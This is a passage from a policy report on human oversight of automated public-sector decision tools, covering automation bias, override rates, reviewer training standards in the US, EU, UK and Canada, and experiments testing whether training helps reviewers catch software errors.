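Reviewers need better judgment to improve on more accurate software, while almost any reviewer can improve on very bad software. About 85% of the flags in Dana's agency are wrong, so a reviewer who decided each one by tossing a coin would cut the error rate to 50%. A fall in errors is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has good judgment.

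The formula gives every mistake equal weight, but some mistakes are often more serious than others. If the 1,000 outputs are all refusals of benefits, the 40 corrections go to people who were owed money, and the 45 new mistakes are payments to people who weren't. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal 25% worse than a wrongful payment should still want this reviewer. The same reasoning supports Medicare Advantage's rule on medical refusals.

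Automation bias makes *c* low, because the reviewer accepts bad outputs. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes *w* high, because people discount a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the human alternative. The literature review in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, covers evidence of both and calls the effect of algorithms on experts "highly contextual". Evidence of one tendency therefore doesn't rule out the other, and an agency could have both in the same office.

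### Police officers and judges

Green gives examples of each from criminal justice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override tools that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They frequently do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

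Mistakes are easier to identify in the London example, because a match is either the right person or not. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice isn't necessarily making a mistake, since pretrial tools leave out things that judges have to consider. The racial difference between defendants with the same score is harder to defend, and it suggests that discretion can add bias as well as remove it.

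### Choosing between job applicants with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan.

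The applicants were real people. Some of their results came from a five-minute addition test, and others from a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

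The warning made little difference, because the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

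The professionals absorbed some of the AI's bias, but they often ignored its advice. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but those with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

The experiment was a hard test of human judgment. The software had learned from the same applicants the professionals were judging, so its advice was probably better than a real employer could expect. The professionals also saw only the facts the software had used, such as age, education and an interview score. They could not call references or check documents, whereas a benefits reviewer with access to pay slips would have evidence from outside the system.

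In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An agency that wants reviewers to challenge a system on fairness grounds probably has to tell them this is part of the job.

### Believing the advice that fits

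People may also check some recommendations less carefully than others. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI selectively, when it supported what they already believed. In one such experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

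The evidence on officials is mixed. In a later version of the teacher experiment, run soon after the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch civil servants didn't show the same pattern. But in another experiment, 124 police officers tended to trust advice that confirmed their own judgment, and showed no general tendency to follow the algorithm. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals' personal preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

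Selective trust would be a serious problem in fraud detection even if reviewers did well on average. A reviewer who expects a certain kind of claimant to cheat would accept flags on those claimants and investigate flags on others. Honest people from a distrusted group would then get the least protection from review, even though biased software may flag them most often.

### Fewer than 1 in 100 overrides in Poland

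Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes it as a simple rule-based system that was supposed to advise caseworkers. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. The third profile was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them very little.

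Staff could change the automated result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics showed them doing so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

Many of the staff didn't trust the system, so automation bias may not explain this. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change. Staff apparently accepted the results because disagreeing took time and carried a risk.

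The override rate also didn't capture much of what staff did, because they could influence the score before the software calculated it. One interview question asked for the main obstacle to finding work and offered 22 possible answers. For *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska interviewed a counsellor who chose "too much competition" when she suspected the real problem was the lack of a formal address. Counsellors could also make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated.

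So human judgment had far more influence than 1% suggests, but it didn't necessarily correct mistakes. A homeless person whom a counsellor steered into the third profile probably got less help as a result. The people affected couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and they had no administrative appeal.

A later study of the same system, *How context matters* (2025), argues that researchers have concentrated on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected their working conditions. It identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology. One organisational influence was money. Job centres with better results received extra funds that they could pay out as bonuses, and one manager told staff to give training to motivated people who were likely to succeed. A counsellor who moved someone with serious difficulties into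 a better-funded profile would have worked against that incentive.

Policy also limited how much counsellors could help by correcting someone's profile, since they couldn't create more places on courses. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received help from an employment programme, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

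The best contrary evidence comes from the child welfare tool in Allegheny County. The tool predicts the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, and staff use the score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some reports. This created a natural experiment, because researchers could later calculate the correct scores.

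*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this result only in passing, as an exception. It deserves more weight because it involved experienced staff, real families and mistakes that had not been planted for the study.

These screeners had an important advantage over the professionals in the Commission's experiment because they had the allegation itself and could notice a low score on a report that sounded dangerous. They also already knew how to do the job without the tool.

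The screeners in the study were less likely to follow a wrong score, but they may not have caught most of the wrong scores. To know whether they improved on the tool overall, an agency would also need to know how many correct scores they overturned. Screeners may also notice a technical fault more easily than a bias they share. If a tool exaggerated the risk in poor families and the screeners did too, the score would look right to them.

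### People with AI, and each alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to do best when people alone did better than the AI alone.

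That pattern fits the formula. If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, it leaves few mistakes to correct and many correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. The pattern also means that one official could say AI had made an office's reviewers more accurate, another could say the reviewers had made the AI less accurate, and both could be right.

An average over such different tasks can't predict the results in a particular agency, but it does put the burden of proof on an agency that claims its reviewers improve on a good system. The analysis supports the second step of Green's argument as a general warning, though Allegheny is an exception.

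### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Reviewers have to stay attentive to catch mistakes, but they have little reason to do so when a system is mostly accurate. A reviewer who handles 25 files a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time will see one mistake every four days on average. *Computer Says No* (2021) explains that people may start to follow the system as a shortcut instead of looking for more information. It cites evidence that reducing reviewers' mental load reduces this tendency.

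Time pressure and complicated tasks make over-reliance on automated systems worse, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. An agency with a long backlog of complicated files has the strongest reason to buy software, but the same backlog makes it hardest for staff to check the software's output.

Reviewers may also defer because they have been told the software is better than they are. Agencies often adopt a system because it predicts more accurately than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This argument is strong for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the reviewer can't look up the answer, but it is much weaker when the software relies on a fact that somebody can check. Dana's reviewer only has to phone the payroll office, and doesn't have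 to predict fraud better than the model does.

Better information about the software's reliability might help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public responded to advice from AI and human analysts. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, and they paid more attention to signs of how much confidence the advice deserved and less to whether it came from a person or a machine. Reviewers should respond to evidence of reliability, but changing fewer answers isn't better in itself, since good advice should change people's minds.

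Fear of blame can make reviewers more careful, but it can also discourage them from correcting the software. *Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly. But the Polish staff feared trouble over changing a result, so leaving a bad one alone was safer for them. If a caseworker is always blamed for a wrong override, but for only one in ten of the software's mistakes that they let through, they minimize blame by overriding only when they are more than 91% sure that the software is wrong. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which also discourages them unless staff must give a reason for agreeing with the software too.

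Software can also change what reviewers think is important. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, often without noticing. A reviewer could therefore read the whole file and still look mainly for whatever the score emphasised.

### Explanations that persuade

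Several policies call for software to explain its outputs so that reviewers can understand them. The evidence that this helps is poor. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people trusted explanations that had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and practice with the algorithm.

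An explanation could still be useful if it gave the reviewer something to check. Dana's reviewer would almost certainly make a phone call after reading "The employer reported two payments of $1,100 on the same day," whereas "Income mismatch: high risk" only explains why the score is high.

Language models make human review more important, because they can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, including a wrong one. Most of the research above tested scores, labels or simple recommendations, and experiments on caseworkers who review a language model's written advice seem to be scarce. A written recommendation contains more statements to compare with the file, so a careful reviewer might catch more mistakes, but a hurried reviewer might read the recommendation instead of the file. A statement such as "Ms Ruiz earned twice what she declared" could also summarize the wage records faithfully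 and still be false, because the records themselves could be wrong.

### How flawed software gains approval

Court rulings give good support to the third step of the argument. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges to correct them without good evidence that they could. OPM's exemption for hiring tools whose output an official independently reviews creates a similar risk.

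Agencies adopt bad software even without the reassurance that a person will check its decisions. Dropping a requirement for human oversight wouldn't have prevented MiDAS's automatic fraud findings or Robodebt's unlawful averaging. Green would make agencies justify using software at all, and doesn't want them to leave decisions to it.

### Who gets the blame

The Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green reports that the companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

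The detective seems to deserve some of the blame, because an officer with such an unreliable tool should have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone. That doesn't excuse the people who chose the tool. Officials can also promote an algorithm and then play down its role when challenged, even before anything goes wrong. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

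Front-line staff don't always take the blame. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and Australia's royal commission examined the decisions of ministers and senior officials. But both followed years of harm to many people. A single wrongful refusal is unlikely to attract that much attention, so people may accept without question that the reviewer made a mistake.

### What an override rate leaves out

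To answer Green, an agency would have to measure how many mistakes its reviewers correct and how many they add. The override rate combines the two. In the next table, three reviewers each handle 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 85 of the 1,000.

| Reviewer | Mistakes corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 105 |
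| C | 0 | 85 | 185 |

All three have an override rate of 8.5%. Reviewer A removes three-quarters of the mistakes, while Reviewer C nearly doubles them.

Staff who rarely override a system can also be influencing its results in some other way, as in Poland. When the override rate is high, some of the overrides may be mistakes, as with some American judges.

Some European guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that no real review is taking place. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but setting a target for how often reviewers disagree would be a mistake. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and a manager expects reviewers to override 10%, reviewers who meet that expectation will wrongly overturn at least eight of every 100 outputs.

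To tell the reviewers apart, the agency has to determine the right answer in a sample of cases, including some where the reviewer agreed with the software. Checking only the overrides would reveal Reviewer C's bad changes but not the mistakes that any of the reviewers had let through. If the agency checked a random sample of 200 accepted outputs from each reviewer, it would expect to find about four mistakes for Reviewer A, 13 for Reviewer B and 22 for Reviewer C.

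## What counts as adequate training for a human reviewer?

Reviewer B, who corrected only 40% of the software's mistakes, might have missed the rest for lack of time or training. OMB requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI, but each agency decides what to teach and what counts as passing. The EU, the UK and Canada describe the job in more detail, but none of them sets a pass mark.

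### The two federal clauses

OMB's training clauses of 2024 and 2025 are nearly identical. Both require agencies to ensure "sufficient" training, assessment and oversight for operators to interpret the AI's output and act on it. Both also recommend, but do not require, periodic training on the particular system and how staff use it, at intervals the agency chooses. Still, an agency would struggle to argue that a general course sufficiently prepares operators to interpret a particular fraud score.

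The main difference is that OMB's 2024 memo also required agencies to "combat any human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)". OMB defined automation bias there partly as a failure to look for contradictory information. It dropped both the phrase and the definition in 2025. Agencies must still prepare operators to "manage associated risks", which could easily include automation bias. But if a course ignores automation bias, an inspector can no longer cite an explicit requirement to address it.

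OMB also dropped a duty to retrain. Under the 2024 memo, an agency had to update or repeat its training if a significant change to the system made that training inaccurate, as could happen if the agency in Dana's case replaced its fraud model with one that makes different mistakes. In 2025, OMB still defined a significant modification partly as one that makes earlier training misleading, but it tied that definition to a new impact assessment rather than new training.

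OMB doesn't specify how many hours of training are "sufficient," how to assess operators, or what happens to those who fail. An agency could call its training sufficient whether it showed reviewers a half-hour video followed by a quiz on data security or gave them a week of practice on old files.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell these agencies apart. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the instructions for the annual inventories, has only one question on training, a multiple-choice question on whether the agency has established "sufficient and periodic training" for operators. It has no field for the content, hours or results of the training, and the question applies only to high-impact systems in full deployment. Many agencies didn't complete this part of the form. Brookings found in April 2026 that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked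 some of the required information about safeguards. That figure covers all the safeguards, so the share without an answer on training may be lower, and some agencies have since filled in their gaps.

### What HHS and VA teach

A general AI literacy course covers how models work, which data staff may enter and how to write a good prompt, and usually warns that the output may be wrong. Training on a specific system covers how often that system is wrong, in which kinds of case, and where in the case file a reviewer can check for errors. OMB's 2025 memo treats the two separately. It has a section on general training for the whole workforce, which OMB expects to improve efficiency and increase the use of AI, while the clause on training operators is in the part about risk.

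HHS's published material on training mostly covers using and building AI, not checking its decisions. The training in HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) ranges from "the basics of prompt engineering" to refining models. Several HHS divisions have their own courses, some of which may be more specific. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* includes plans for separate training for roles such as clinician, regulator and grants manager. Its suggested measures of success include time saved, active users and "automation coverage". A reviewer who approved every output without reading it would score very well on time saved, and none of the workforce measures would reveal the problem.

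HHS's two high-impact uses weren't yet deployed, so OMB's question about training didn't apply to them, but VA has many such systems in use. In *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, Worthington (2024), then VA's chief AI officer, listed courses for all employees, for managers and for executives, including "Data Bias and Ethical Considerations in AI" and "Embracing Risk and Learning from Setbacks with AI Projects". VA's *Building the Future* (2025) listed "a few pre-recorded training courses" among the department's AI training and support, and called AI literacy uneven. VA planned a general course on generative AI for every employee who works at a computer.

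General training can't make up for missing information about a tool's mistakes. More than 15,000 VA staff were using the department's two chat tools when the inspector general reviewed them. HIPAA Journal reports that clinical users received general training, but that VA didn't centrally evaluate the prompts or the output. Trainers would therefore have had no central record of the tools' typical errors in patient summaries to show clinicians.

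VA has better information about some other systems. One tool fills in memoranda about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and claims processors then complete them. Military Times reports that the tool has been used for more than 181,000 forms and has an accuracy rate of 98.12%. If the rate refers to whole forms, about 3,400 of them contained a mistake. A course on this tool could go beyond a general course's warning that AI is sometimes wrong by showing claims processors fifty of the wrong forms and what they had in common.

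VA says that operators of its deployed high-impact systems receive training, and some of it may be very good. But neither VA nor HHS appears to have published a pass mark for reviewer training or any data on how many mistakes its trained reviewers catch.

### Standards in Europe, the UK and Canada

The EU's AI Act divides the work between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

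- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output in a particular case
- interrupt the system or stop it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in it. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare. The Act covers general AI literacy separately from oversight, in an article that took effect in February 2025.

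Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

Under guidelines on European data protection law that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the "authority and competence" to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) adopted the same test in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* and added advice on training. It wants reviewers to know the system's limits, anticipate when it may mislead them, and have a sense of how often it is wrong. They should be able to give reasons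 for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one. The ICO also wants reviewers to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, a confidence the Polish job centre staff lacked.

Reviewers need both the competence and the authority to override the software. Training can teach them when to override it, but only their managers can make it safe to do so. If an agency's reviewers rarely override the software, the cause may be a lack of authority, which more training would not fix.

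Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases its training requirements on each system's impact. Federal departments complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, which range from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones.

| Impact level | Training duty |
|---|---|
| I | None |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functions |
| III | Documentation, and courses that staff must complete |
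| IV | Documentation, recurring courses, and a way to verify that staff completed them |

At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision. The directive covers hand-written rules as well as learned models, so unlike OMB's memo, it would have applied to a system like MiDAS. However, a department might reasonably place a delayed payment like Dana's at level II, because the effects are usually short and reversible. Her reviewer would then get a manual but no course. Even at level IV, the department only has to verify that staff finished the training, which doesn't show that they can do the job.

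### What the reviewer has to be able to do

These standards mostly describe qualities such as competence and awareness. Working through one case gives a more exact list of what reviewers need to learn. The software marked Irene Novak's request for a back injection as not meeting Medicare's criteria because her notes didn't mention any earlier treatment.

The reviewer first has to know what the software is for and how it usually goes wrong. The software compares documents with coverage criteria, so it cannot distinguish a page the clinic forgot to send from a treatment Irene never had.

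The reviewer also needs to know roughly how often such findings are mistaken, which requires reasoning with base rates. VA, for example, uses a model to spot thieves who redirect veterans' payments, but only one or two of every 1,000 changes to direct deposit details are fraudulent. Suppose the model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest changes. Among 100,000 changes, 200 of them fraudulent, it would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 998. An investigator told only that the model was "99% accurate" on honest changes might assume that nearly every flag was right, when about 85% were wrong.

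The reviewer next looks for evidence that the software didn't use. For Irene, that is an old referral letter mentioning six months of physiotherapy, or a call to her clinic. The reviewer then has to judge her individual case, for instance whether that physiotherapy satisfies the criterion, or whether she had a medical reason to stop early. This takes clinical knowledge, which training in AI doesn't provide.

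If the software was wrong, the reviewer has to override it, which requires knowing which screen to use and whose approval, if anyone's, is needed. The reviewer should also record a reason that points to evidence, such as the date of the referral letter. "The system recommended refusal" isn't a reason, because it applies equally to correct and mistaken refusals.

Finally, the reviewer has to recognise when a mistake is part of a larger problem. If three requests from the same clinic arrive in a week without their second page, correcting those three won't help the next patient whose request is missing a page. Somebody has to tell an official who can fix the upload or pause the refusals, and the reviewer needs to know who that official is.

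### A sample course for a Medicare claims reviewer

The following two-day course is for a hypothetical nurse who will review the software's findings on requests like Irene's. The nurse is already licensed and knows Medicare's coverage criteria.

| Session | Hours | Exercise | To pass, the reviewer must |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's purpose and mistakes | 3 | Read 40 past findings, half of which senior clinicians reversed | Identify the most common causes of error |
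| Base rates | 1 | Work out how many of 100 findings are wrong at three different error rates | Explain why the same finding deserves more doubt in one setting than in another |
| Finding other evidence | 4 | Search 12 full patient records before seeing the software's result | Find the deciding document in at least 10 |
| Judging the case | 4 | Decide 12 requests, then compare the answers with those of two senior clinicians | Justify each answer from the coverage criteria |
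| Overriding and recording reasons | 2 | Reverse six findings and confirm six others in a practice copy of the system | Complete all 12 without help and cite evidence for each |
| Escalating | 2 | Go through a week of files from a clinic whose uploads lose pages | Spot the pattern and report it to the right official |

Half of the 16 hours of training cover finding evidence and judging cases, because a reviewer who can't do these things has nothing to compare with the software's answer. Only the first two sessions are mainly about AI. In the third, the nurse reads the records before seeing the software's finding, so that the finding doesn't determine what the nurse looks for.

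The course takes 16 hours, as long as 48 reviews of 20 minutes each, which is little time for a job that someone may do for years. The teaching material is harder to provide, because an agency can't assemble 40 past findings with known answers unless it has been working out which of its decisions were wrong. The nurse will also need time to apply the training.

The agency would need to repeat the first session whenever a new version of the software made different mistakes. It might also shorten the course for experienced reviewers who could already pass the exercises.

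### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An agency can test whether a reviewer catches mistakes in routine work by using seeded errors, which are cases with a known mistake placed among the real ones. Passing a classroom exercise doesn't show that the reviewer will catch mistakes on the job.

For years, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and luggage at US airports, has tested its screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection. While a screener examines X-rays of real bags, the software occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb to one of them. The screener doesn't know which bags are tests. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software shows a message that the threat was artificial. TSA knows the right answer because the software added the image, so the system can record whether the screener caught it.

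The method still depends on good records. GAO reported in 2016 that TSA's data from these tests were incomplete, which limited what the agency could learn about its screeners.

The airport system mainly tests whether a person notices an object, whereas a claims test would need to measure whether a reviewer notices that the software's advice is wrong. To build a seeded error, an agency could take a closed request that two senior clinicians agree Medicare should cover, change the identifying details, and attach a plausible refusal. The ICO has suggested a similar "mystery shopping" exercise in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading data. The errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers would score too well on absurd ones. The agency must also remove each test before it produces a letter or a payment, and count the time spent on tests as part of the reviewer's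 workload.

Suppose the nurse catches 18 of 30 seeded errors, a score of 60%. With so few cases, luck matters a good deal. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of seeded errors. Here it gives 60% plus or minus about 18 percentage points, or roughly 42% to 78%. The nurse might really be catching fewer than half of such mistakes, or more than three-quarters.

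An agency with a pass mark of 70% should be slow to punish a reviewer who catches 18 of 30 seeded errors, because a reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes in the long run would score 18 or lower about one time in six. If the reviewer scored the same 60% on 120 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval would narrow to between 51% and 69%, but reviewing 120 files at 20 minutes each takes 40 hours. The agency can measure a group more precisely. If 20 reviewers each took the 30-case test and together caught 360 of the 600 errors, the interval would be about 56% to 64%, assuming that results from the same reviewer are no more alike than results from different reviewers. That is precise enough to show that the group falls short of 70%.

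The agency also has to choose between speed and realism. If it adds all 30 errors in one week, reviewers will probably notice and become unusually careful. If it adds one error for every 100 real files, a reviewer who handles 21 files a day will need about seven months to see all 30.

### Why the test needs correct cases

A reviewer who rejected everything the software produced would catch all 30 seeded errors and get a perfect score. The agency therefore also has to include outputs that are known to be correct, and count how many the reviewer wrongly overturns. These could come from the reviewer's real cases, if senior clinicians re-examined some of them to establish which outputs were correct.

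Suppose the nurse also reviews 70 correct outputs and overturns seven of them, or 10%. By the earlier formula, a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overturns 10% of correct ones improves the results only if the software is wrong in more than about 14% of cases.

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, 1,000 outputs contain 100 mistakes. The nurse corrects 60 of them but wrongly overturns 90 correct outputs, leaving 130 mistakes. If the agency had tested the nurse only on seeded errors, it would have had reason to make the nurse more suspicious, which could easily have added more mistakes. If training instead halved the number of correct outputs the nurse overturned, and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 85.

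## Does training make reviewers better at catching mistakes?

The nurse caught 60% of the seeded errors and wrongly overturned 10% of the correct outputs. Good training would help a reviewer catch more errors without wrongly overturning more correct outputs. Many experiments on automation bias report only the share of errors caught. Most also test people in a single sitting, so they can't show whether a benefit lasts for weeks or months.

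### Warning people about automation bias

The simplest form of training is a warning. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes a test of one on 144 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. While they tracked a target with a joystick, an automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or map.

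The first group of students had the ordinary training and learned that they could check the aid's instructions. The second group learned that they had to check them, and the third was also warned about automation bias and the errors it causes. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The warning cut these errors by about a third, but students who heard it still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. It had no effect on how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce. The order to check made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" on the screen.

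Skitka concentrated on these two kinds of error, so it is unclear whether the warned students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with Skitka's result if "prevented" means eliminated. A half-hour talk that removed a third of these errors would be well worth the time, but an agency couldn't rely on it alone.

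Another of Skitka's experiments may explain why orders to check do so little. Seventy students imagined being pilots with a failing engine. The computer and the gauges indicated different engines, and the students knew how reliable each source was. Over 18 choices, they showed no general preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. The students in the flight simulator probably failed to check the gauges, rather than weighing and dismissing them. If so, putting Dana's pay slips beside her fraud score might help her reviewer more than a lecture on automation bias.

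### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

The most relevant test of trained professionals took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and is reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The training was four hours longer than the sample course for the Medicare nurse.

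Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which doctors had received the flawed advice then scored everyone's reasoning.

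| | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If these doctors did as well on those three as the first group did, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That would mean they resisted many of the errors or never consulted the advice, but flawed advice still lowered their accuracy in those cases by almost 29 percentage points.

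The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show how much the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, has the same limitation.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the same team, tested a way to help trained doctors while they worked. The team gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating from the judgments of three other language models. Doctors with this help scored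 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the traffic light gave the doctors new evidence about the case in front of them, which training doesn't do. The headline result also combines flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

### Explaining how the system works

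A course on how a system works should help reviewers recognise its weak points. Researchers have mostly tested on-screen explanations of individual outputs, which are narrower than a course, and the newer results are about as discouraging as those Green cited. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment with tutors and members of the public, participants relied more on wrong suggestions when these came with written reasoning. Highlighting the relevant text made no significant difference. Given only the written reasoning, the tutors were no better than the public at resisting wrong suggestions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

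Reviewers can score higher without getting better at catching mistakes. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of cases. The figure rose to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of data. It rose because they followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right, not because they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants who followed it every time would have scored 75%.

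*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review published in April 2026, found mixed results for common ways of helping people rely on AI appropriately. Several had no effect or a negative one, and the review lists displays of the AI's uncertainty among those with no effect.

### Practising with a system that fails

Reviewers may learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. In a laboratory experiment published in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail on rare occasions during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

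Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that the benefit can be narrow in a related experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, which also had 24 participants. Some participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might happen. The first group watched more carefully for faults that triggered no alarm and overlooked fewer of them. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and followed just as many wrong ones. A Medicare nurse who practises on requests with missing pages may therefore be no better at noticing that the software has applied the wrong coverage criterion.

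Exposing reviewers to an AI's errors doesn't always make them better at checking its work. In *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they did afterwards. One possible reason is that people learn little from errors they don't notice.

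### Accountability and feedback

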